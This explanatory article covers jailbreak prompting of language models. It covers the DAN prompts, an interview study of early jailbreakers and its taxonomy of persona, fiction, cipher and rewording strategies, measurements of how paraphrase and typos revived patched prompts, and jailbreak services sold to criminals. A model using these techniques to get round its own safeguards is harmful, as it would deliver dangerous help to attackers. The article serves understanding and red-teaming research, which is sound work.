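# Jailbreak prompting by red-teamers: how it works and why fixing single prompts tends to fail

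## Safety training, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Jailbreak prompting means writing requests that get a language model to give answers its developer has trained it to withhold. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with making explosives or breaking into computer networks. Ever since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have found wordings that get past this training. Some of them mean harm, while others, called red-teamers, try to find the failures before those people do. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can often stop that particular prompt, but a reworded version may well work soon afterwards, largely because of how models learn to refuse requests.

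### How a model learns to refuse

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models are built with deep learning, so they learn their tasks from data rather than following hand-written instructions as ordinary software does. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures its mistakes and adjusts its weights, the many numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect each other. Because what the model learns is stored in these numbers, it has no line of code that forbids helping with explosives.

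In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, including kinds the developer doesn't want it to.

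The next stage turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) describes the steps used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, people write a small set of ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses those comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how a human would rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

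Safety training teaches a model to decline requests its developer considers harmful, mostly with the same methods used in its other training. Developers include refusals among the ideal answers the model learns from, and raters prefer refusals when a request is dangerous. Nearly all leading developers also practise adversarial training, in which they write attacks, try them on the model and train it to handle them properly.

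Safety training methods differ between companies. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long written account of the values it wants them to have, and concedes that their outputs "might not always adhere" to it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces misbehaviour by models acting as autonomous agents largely to pre-training, and finds that later training did not sufficiently discourage it. At the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of that later training was ordinary chat with human feedback.

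Safety training also leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the usual result is a model that could produce a harmful answer but has learned not to. Developers can try to filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of catching everything. Some knowledge also has both good and harmful uses. For example, a model that writes excellent code can also help someone break into computer systems.

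### The soup-recipe assistant

As a harmless example, suppose a restaurant company runs a cooking assistant on a language model trained on the company's files. The assistant may discuss any dish, but it must never reveal the recipe for the house soup. The company writes that rule into the system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation. It also trains the model on sample conversations in which a customer asks for the recipe and the assistant declines.

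When a customer asks outright for the house soup recipe, the model apologizes briefly and offers a different soup. Another customer, without mentioning a recipe, asks for a story about an old cook who teaches an apprentice to make the soup, with plenty of kitchen detail. The model has been trained extensively to write stories but never to decline this one, so the dialogue may well include the ingredients and quantities.

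The secret was the same in both requests, but the second did not look much like the examples the company had used to show the model what to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum's commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the general problem. Machine learning uses the training data to approximate the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. Better data sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly.

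The boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers is also blurred, even without a jailbreak. A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on 876 plainly worded harmful requests. Each model received each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random draws), and a model from another family judged the 70,080 answers. The same model could refuse a request under one setting and answer it under another. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, so the leading commercial systems may be more consistent.

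*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that, on seven models, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would refuse, before it had produced any words. The formula scored between 0.992 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, always took its most likely token, 87 of its 91 refusals on a set of harmful requests opened with the same four words of apology. At a temperature of 2, twice the highest setting in the other experiment, 43% of the answers to requests the model would otherwise have refused departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began like any known refusal, though this does not necessarily make them harmful answers.

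Refusal looks more like a habit that certain prompts trigger than like a rule. If so, a prompt that makes the same request but puts the model in a different internal state can fail to trigger it.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Like many others, the story about the old cook exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, which researchers call competing objectives.

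Jailbreaks vary widely in how many forbidden requests they work on. Suppose the restaurant company has a whole book of secret recipes. If the story framing gets the model to reveal most of them, it is a universal jailbreak. A trick that reveals only the soup recipe is a narrow jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of AI systems, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. CNAS sets no threshold and requires only that the same added text work across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Two reports of a "universal jailbreak" can therefore describe quite different findings. Because a jailbreak's seriousness also depends on other factors, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has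 proposed a severity scale, as Kumari reports in *Explained*.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person or another AI model with a written rubric, and the rate depends on the judge's standards, such as whether harmful instructions with a wrong quantity count as a success. The rate also depends on whether an attempt means one try or several. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 7% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in ten tries about 52% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report a similar figure for skilled attackers, who succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, according to developers' own reports on models released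 up to July 2025.

Researchers also sort attacks by how they run. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes depending on how the target or its defence responds. Timm and colleagues call adaptive attacks dynamic and treat the search against a live target as their defining feature. A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages in one conversation and can be static or adaptive. If the customer sends the same three prepared follow-up questions whatever the assistant replies, her attack is still static.

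### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison has complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and he insists that the two are different (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker. In a prompt injection, hostile text reaches the model through something it processes on a user's behalf, such as a document or a web page, and the user may be the victim.

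In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the system to approve him, and the model acts on it. David C says this works because a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and only ever predicts the next token from all of it.

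But people don't use these terms consistently. NIST classifies the CV case as "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user's own text overrides the developer's instructions, which includes some jailbreaks. The tests that produced the ten-tries figure above were also called prompt injection tests.

### Patching a program and patching a model

The comparison in David C's title also shows why a patch, a change made to stop a known jailbreak, so often disappoints people who are used to ordinary software. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database treats anything entered in the form as data. This fixes the underlying flaw, so it also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet.

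A trained model has no such place to make the repair. The developer can block the offending words, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. The developer can also train the model on the new jailbreak and hope it learns the general lesson. Bengio and colleagues call the result a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. In the restaurant example, the company adds the story about the old cook to its training conversations, and the assistant now declines stories about cooks. The company has to test the assistant to find out how it will treat a request in some third form.

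Training is also imprecise because it shifts weights that the model uses for everything, whereas a programmer can change one function and leave the rest of the program alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Red-teamers already assume that patches are narrow. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to work less well, because providers patch the exact versions that circulate widely. So they wrote a new prompt for each published attack, using the same mechanism.

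### The layers around a deployed model

No safeguard works every time, so developers combine several. Bengio and colleagues compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes but the holes seldom line up. Safety training is the safeguard built into the model itself. Developers also use safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones. Some classifiers analyze the model's internal signals instead of its text.

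A classifier can catch what the model misses. If the restaurant company runs one on every outgoing answer to look for the soup's combination of ingredients, it has a fair chance of stopping the recipe even inside a story. But it may also block a customer who asks how to make a similar soup at home. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive, and tightening the classifier to stop more attacks usually causes more of them. Classifiers also need extra computing power.

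Account monitoring works more slowly. The company looks at what users do over time and can cut off those who appear to be misusing the service. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to spot and that enforcement can hinder honest safety research. Access controls limit who can use a capability, for example by requiring a verified identity.

All these outer layers depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. With some technical skill, they can also retrain it to weaken its refusals.

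### Where red-teaming comes from

The term "red team" comes from the military. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US armed forces used it as early as the 1960s when they modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, with a blue team representing the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who deliberately attack its systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, while an optional blue team responds. That paper already suggested red-teaming AI.

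According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out, apart from those with a military or cybersecurity background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

Red-teaming is attacking a system with good intent, to find its failures before others do. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that, for generative AI, the term increasingly also means deliberately provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, alongside the older concern with security. Microsoft's red team, which drew on its work with over 100 products for *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tries to imitate real attacks on whole systems. This matters for jailbreaks because a prompt that beats a bare model may still be blocked by a classifier in the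 finished product.

Developers now run their own red teams and pay outside researchers who report exploits. They also let government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release.

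## Who writes jailbreak prompts and why: an interview study

The first jailbreaks of ChatGPT came mostly from people who experimented on their own and posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, published in PLOS ONE in January 2025, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people to learn who they were, why they did it and how they worked. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release.

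### Twenty-eight interviews

The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them who else they should talk to. The interviewees included software engineers, academics, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to try to break into their systems), an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Few were women, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

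The researchers interviewed participants by video call for just under an hour on average, and did not tell them the study's aims until the end. After the first interview, the researchers also asked participants to attack a model live on a shared screen, because a concrete example made it much easier to talk about what they were doing.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology that is suitable when too little is known about a subject to form a hypothesis. Researchers build a theory from what people tell them and adjust later interviews based on earlier ones. They can stop when new interviews no longer change their categories, and the three researchers in this study judged that they had reached that point after 28 interviews.

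The researchers first attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts. They then grouped the tags into 16 categories, such as motivation, community and metaphor, and worked out how the categories related to the central activity. For the list of attack strategies, they reread the 190 passages tagged "strategy" and the 134 tagged "tool", sorted them by similarity, and checked the resulting descriptions against the transcripts. These steps take judgement, and another team might have tagged and grouped the passages differently. One author tagged the last 13 interviews alone, and another had been one of the first interviewees.

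### What the participants thought they were doing

The participants had no common name for their hobby. Six called it "prompt engineering", four called it "red-teaming", and others suggested "scrying" or "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red-teaming" only after their analysis, because the activity seemed to them limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual and communal, and seemed to depend on what they call an "alchemist mindset".

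"Limit-seeking" separates these attacks from ordinary skilled prompting. One participant said that a prompt engineer tries to get what he wants from a model, whereas a red-teamer tries to get something its creators did not want. Participants mostly used metaphors about boundaries, most often describing the model as a fortress with walls and guards.

The evidence that the activity is non-malicious is weaker. Participants said they did not want to do harm, but Inie and colleagues concede that few people would confess a crime to an interviewer. They also define red-teaming as non-malicious, and they studied only people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which excludes anyone who finds a jailbreak and quietly uses it for fraud.

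The word "manual" also partly reflects a choice to study people who write prompts by hand, leaving aside the programs that researchers had already built to attack language models automatically. The study's researchers were struck that, for the first time, someone could hack a computer system in plain English without knowing how to program.

The interviewers describe red-teaming as communal because participants constantly borrowed from each other and took care to give credit. One participant estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who passed ideas around in group chats as if in an improvised comedy. Professional red-teamers had their own invitation-only Slack channel. Even people on company red teams, who had spent a lot of time designing their methods, said they had started over and copied what Twitter users did.

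The alchemist mindset is a willingness to try things without knowing why they work. Alchemists mixed substances without a theory of how they would react, and participants did much the same with words. One participant objected to the term "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". He also thought talk of magic kept people honest by reminding them how little they understood. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that more senior interviewees were more likely to use such language.

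### Motives and working habits

Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. They were curious whether a model would do a certain thing, and one described falling into a kind of trance and spending an hour or two on an attempt he hadn't meant to start. Some played games with known objectives, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead, and a few made art.

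Many also worried about harms, most often misinformation, automated hacking, and the ease of attacking any product that takes instructions in ordinary language. Several doubted that rude or offensive answers, which got most of the press coverage, mattered nearly as much. One participant wanted to show the public that the head of OpenAI did not have his models under control.

Outside rewards mattered less, but they already motivated some participants. Some were paid to do this work or hoped to be, and one said he wanted somebody to hire him. Others liked the attention, since a good screenshot could reach 100,000 people.

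Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They usually decided what to try next as they went, relying on a feel for the model that came from long practice. Few kept proper records, though many thought they should, and one described his notes as a jumbled mess. To check whether an attack had really worked, some wrote their own system prompt containing a secret, similar to the soup recipe, and saw whether the model revealed it.

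The interviewees did not expect any single prompt to last, because developers were blocking attacks from week to week during the interviews. But none of them thought jailbreaking would end. When asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, one participant with professional experience could not recall a time when his team had failed.

### Twelve strategies

Inie and colleagues sort participants' methods into five families, which contain 12 strategies and 35 techniques. One technique counts twice because it belongs to two strategies. The families differ mainly in which aspect of the request's appearance the attacker changes.

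Language strategies change the form of a request but not its content. An attacker may write the request in computer code or a cipher, or change its tone or politeness. A customer of the restaurant might ask for the soup as a database table instead of a recipe. The study also includes prompt injection in this category, in the sense of text made to look like an instruction from the system's operator.

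Rhetorical strategies borrow from everyday persuasion to make a request seem more reasonable or less important. The attacker may hide the request in another task, such as a translation, start with something small and gradually ask for more, or claim to be acting for a good cause. Socratic questioning, also in this family, instead tests whether the model will supply a stereotype. The attacker asks innocent-sounding questions that allude to a group of people without insulting them.

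In the third family, possible worlds, the attacker describes a setting with different rules. The attacker may ask the model to act as an imaginary computer that permits everything, or to answer from within a world where the forbidden thing is normal or urgently needed. In the soup example, this could be a country whose laws require every kitchen to publish its recipes.

Fictionalizing strategies are more modest, in that the attacker keeps the world as it is and changes the kind of text the model seems to be writing, or who seems to be speaking. Examples include the story about the old cook and her apprentice and the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play a character without restrictions. One participant described a safety check that worked by describing a person who monitored incoming prompts. Attackers continued the story so that this person died, and the model carried on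 from there. He thought the check had only ever been part of a narrative, because the model is a program that continues text.

The last family, stratagems, can leave the request unchanged. The attacker asks for a new answer, starts a new conversation or raises the temperature, hoping for a different result. He can also ask the model how he should have phrased the question.

A patch for stories about cooks blocks only part of one strategy, and the restaurant's customers can still try codes, imaginary countries and repeated attempts. One participant predicted that blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions would stop working first, and that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what is appropriate would be harder to fix. Inie similarly told Dolan in 2025 that the wording of an attack seldom transfers from one model to another, but the strategy behind it usually does.

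The interviews can't confirm that, because the researchers never measured how often anything worked. They also chose not to count how many participants held a given opinion, and a technique could enter the list if a single person used it. Later taxonomies, such as FAR.AI's with 67 techniques, overlap heavily with theirs, which suggests that they missed few of the main ideas. The overlap doesn't show that those ideas still work on current models, and many of the techniques that participants demonstrated had stopped working on the most popular models by publication. The sample also consists of the most visible and enthusiastic jailbreakers from one winter, who had reason to remember their successes more than their failures.

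### From hobby to profession

Jailbreaking has since grown well beyond the dozen people on Twitter. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on Guardian reporting, describes a field full of freelancers and specialist firms. Within a year, some 30,000 people entered HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking contest that large AI companies helped to fund. David McCarthy, who lives in California, runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who swap techniques.

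The winner of that contest, Valen Tagliabue, spent much of 2025 testing Claude with Anthropic. He trained in psychology and specialises in flattering, confusing or emotionally pressuring models. According to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, he works mainly to make the systems safer, not for the money, and he was in tears the day after one of his successes, after hours of manipulating something that answered him.

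The same article lists other motives in the online groups, including annoyance at the companies' filters and some much darker ones. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. "Non-malicious" may still describe red-teamers fairly, but it doesn't describe everyone who writes jailbreaks, and may never have.

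Company practice now least resembles the way the alchemists worked. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers at clients of the data company Scale AI and elsewhere to agree on what counts as a violation before starting. They score the request separately from the answer and have security experts judge whether the result is dangerous. At NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, a poor result can delay a model's release. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* repeats the study's five characteristics, then gives the company's own definition of the work as systematic testing for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour. That definition requires neither a human prompt-writer nor a community, and testers now do the work because their job or a regulator requires it rather than out of curiosity.

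*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews. Interviewees with red-teaming experience in other fields often objected that writing prompts is too narrow an activity to be called red-teaming. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, where many failures begin.

### How much of the work is still manual

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. In many of its 30 challenges, the user tries to get a model to reveal a secret. Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program. The researchers sorted the sessions using simple rules on volume and speed, then a trained classifier, and finally two language models as judges. They classified about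 96% of sessions as manual and estimated that 5.2% of users automated at least some of their attempts.

Automation probably accounts for a far larger share of the prompts than of the users. One user sent 37,698 attempts, over a sixth of the total. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they took on, so a program that can keep trying long after a person would tire has an advantage.

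Mulla and colleagues found that users who used automation solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation may not explain the whole difference, because people who can write an attack script may well be better attackers to begin with, and more than half of the "automated" cases mixed scripts with manual work. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who used automation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cautions against simple comparisons of this kind because open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and because an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

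Published research, by contrast, mostly covers automated red-teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual. This count leaves out most hobbyist work, since hobbyists rarely write papers, and a new attack program is easier to publish than an afternoon of trial and error.

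Employers seem to want both manual skill and automation. An Anthropic job advertisement described in Exame's *O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026) asks for experience in getting past models' protections and stresses the ability to automate tests. NVIDIA stores known exploits in garak, a free scanner that checks a model for more than 120 kinds of weakness, and leaves the search for new exploits to people. Its red-teamers may back off when they sense that a model is about to refuse, or keep pushing when they sense that it is close to complying. A developer can train a model to pass any published set of prompts, so a good score on the scanner doesn't show that the model is secure.

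People also shape automated attacks. Feffer and colleagues gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions, adapted from five sets written for human red-teamers, and ran 22,500 adaptive attacks on five open-weight models. Only the instructions differed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm.

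## The "Do Anything Now" prompts and the fixes that followed

Reddit users developed what became the best-known jailbreak of ChatGPT, called DAN or "Do Anything Now", in the winter of 2022–23, while researchers were interviewing jailbreakers. It was a long message in plain English that told ChatGPT to play another AI that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. According to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, the prompt appeared on Reddit within a month of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Its author, an electrical engineering student with the username walkerspider, told Business Insider that he got the idea while scrolling through r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum full of people making "evil" versions of the chatbot.

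CNAS describes DAN as a universal jailbreak because users could add the same text to almost any forbidden request, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content. They could also copy the text without understanding why it worked.

OpenAI responded by retraining the model. A news report that Willison (2023) quoted in March said the company had already updated ChatGPT several times since November. For this adversarial training, its researchers had one chatbot attack another and collected the attacks that worked. But Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the DEF CON red-teaming exercise, told Fortune (2023) that the approach to fixing flaws was "scattershot". She said people's discoveries went viral on Twitter, and a company might fix one if it was bad enough or the person complaining was influential.

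Users responded to the updates with new versions of the prompt. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023, around the time of an OpenAI crackdown, and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. Version 5.0 turned the prompt into a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost four each time it failed to answer as DAN, and "died" when it ran out. Its creator thought this seemed to scare the model into complying. By 7 February, Kotaku was describing version 6.0.

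This account of patches and counter-patches is based on user reports. Nobody measured how often each version worked before and after an update. ChatGPT's replies are partly random, so someone whose prompt failed twice in a row could easily have blamed a patch that didn't exist.

### Why a persona can change the answer

Vice called role play the key to getting past ChatGPT's filters. It probably works because a language model continues a text in a way that fits whoever seems to be speaking. Safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse in its own role as a helpful assistant, so a refusal fits the text less well when the prompt sets up a character who has no rules. For example, a customer of the restaurant might ask the cooking assistant to play a chef who has just quit and owes his old employer nothing.

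Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a case in *Do Anything Now* that fits this explanation. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, a jailbreak that cast it as a character devoted to pleasing men, then asked for a series of political campaign emails. The model had readily written such emails without the jailbreak, but now it declined because they were not part of its character's role. One example doesn't establish the mechanism, but here the persona seems to have determined the answer even though the result was a refusal.

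Banning role play would also block the many people who use it for games and stories. When Shen and colleagues mapped thousands of prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests to play a character. A filter based only on a prompt's general meaning would therefore have trouble telling them apart.

### A year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites where users exchange prompts, and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' own labels. As a check, three people independently classified 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

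Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept revising and posting them over more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 in 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Most jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023. After that, about three quarters came from the prompt-sharing websites.

To find out which prompts descended from which, the researchers compared every pair using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked any two prompts whose similarity was above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical, then ran an algorithm that found 131 densely linked groups. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups typically circulated for 42 days between two accounts. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average and were shared by 24 accounts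 each.

The original DAN and its close copies form one of those 11 groups. The earliest copy in the data dates from 8 January 2023 and the last from October, and Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have stopped them from circulating. Prompts in a second group combined the persona with several other tricks, were more than twice as long, and circulated until November. These dates show how long people kept sharing the prompts, which may be longer than the prompts kept working.

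Because the method compares spelling, a thorough rewrite of DAN would end up in a different group even if the idea stayed the same. This seems to have happened quite often. "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic terms in four of the 11 large groups, and "BetterDAN" is in a fifth. The number 131 therefore overstates how many separate ideas jailbreakers had, and the successful ideas probably survived longer than the grouping suggests.

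### Six models and 390 forbidden questions

For the test, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited, and checked them by hand. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question, not if it just described the topic in general terms. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak.

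| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The figures in the first column are so high because OpenAI's list of prohibited uses included political lobbying and tailored legal or financial advice, and models often helped with these anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. The effect of a jailbreak is much clearer for crimes such as fraud. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 1% of the fraud questions when asked plainly, 63% with an average jailbreak, and all of them with the best one.

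Most of these prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the best of them also worked on models from four other developers. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. A prompt's popularity was a poor guide to its success rate, since 16 of 129 prompts sampled from the small groups also succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. Jailbreakers kept making prompts longer by adding rules, threats and points systems, but the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and could easily have been due to chance.

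These models are old, and CNAS calls the systems of that period trivial to jailbreak, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well DAN would work today. The study is more useful for showing what happened when OpenAI changed one of the models.

### What the November 2023 update stopped

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 released at different times. Between the March and June versions, the average success rate fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 67.1%. This is hard to reconcile with users' stories of constant patching. OpenAI may have added protections to the ChatGPT website that did not apply to the versions for programmers that the researchers tested, or users may have read too much into a few refusals.

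With the version of 6 November, the average success rate fell to 10.3% and the best prompt's rate fell to 47.7%. Of the 55 prompts, 39 now worked less than a tenth of the time. But the model answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before, 41.6% of the time, so OpenAI had not made it more cautious about the subjects themselves. The researchers then attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the model refused those too. They suspect OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text, whatever the user asked.

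If so, changing the text should weaken the safeguard. Shen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model reword them, and added random typing errors. The best prompt's success rate recovered from 47.7% to 60% after translation, to about 70% after rewording, and to 85.7% with errors in a tenth of its words. Producing a variant that beat the original usually took fewer than four tries. None of these changes required a new idea or knowledge of how the safeguard worked.

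The fix still achieved more than that result suggests. Across all 55 prompts, average success after rewording never rose above 38.8%, compared with 41.6% for asking directly, so most of the old prompts still worked less well than using no jailbreak. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can identify it from the answers. Deliberate rewording may also succeed more often than random typing errors, though the study didn't test this.

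Three prompts from the small groups didn't need rewording and still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. Two of them came from Discord, where some users had asked others not to post their prompts publicly so that the prompts would escape detection. One of the large groups of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer who collects jailbreaks from public forums will see such prompts late, if at all.

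Separate filters did not reliably stop these prompts either. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that screens answers, cut the best prompt's success rate on the March version by 43 percentage points, but cut the average across prompts by only nine. Two tools from other suppliers cut the average by three points or less.

The DAN measurements therefore cover only one large update to one model and the rewordings that partly undid it. They support the users' view that a known prompt can stop working while close variants still get through. They can't show how many times this happened, or whether OpenAI could eventually have blocked variants before users found them. OpenAI could not realistically have listed every variant in advance, because even the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's later taxonomy can be combined in so many ways.

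### Jailbreaks for sale

Some people tried to make money from the same prompts. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 212 applications that used language models to produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Criminals were selling only 14 of them on underground markets. The other 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, sites where users can build an application on a company's model by adding their own instructions.

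The researchers found the 14 by searching 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. They bought seven of the services and got two more as free samples. They also paid for others, including the much-publicised WormGPT, but received nothing.

Three of the 14 services each consisted of a jailbreak prompt for a commercial model. A fourth, EscapeGPT, probably did as well, because its network traffic contained references to GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak, and its hidden instructions resembled a prompt that was already public. Several others used uncensored models, which had no refusals to get around. Jailbreaks were much more common among the public chatbots, 174 of which ran on GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues usually got chatbots to reveal hidden instructions by asking them to repeat the start of their own text. In all, the researchers recovered 182 jailbreak prompts.

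WormGPT took in at least $28,325 in under two months in 2023, judging by payments to two cryptocurrency addresses. The nine services generated 50 programs to exploit two known software flaws, but only 22 compiled and none of those worked. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. The researchers also looked for the services' output in collections of real attacks and found no match, although they had only 71 real emails to compare.

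All three jailbreak-based services were still accessible in March 2024, four months after the GPT-3.5 update, though this doesn't show that their prompts still worked. Three other services had closed because OpenAI withdrew the older, uncensored models they depended on, a result that patching prompts couldn't be relied on to produce.

WormGPT's makers announced its closure in 2023, but others have reused the name. According to Inc. Russia, the security company Cato found two later versions that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with a system prompt telling the model to ignore its restrictions. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that analysts at Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined leaked code from another such service. The code contained an ordinary open Mistral model whose system prompt told it to play an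 AI without limits, much as DAN had. The service could not generate self-altering viruses as advertised, and it mainly retold public articles on security. Only about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

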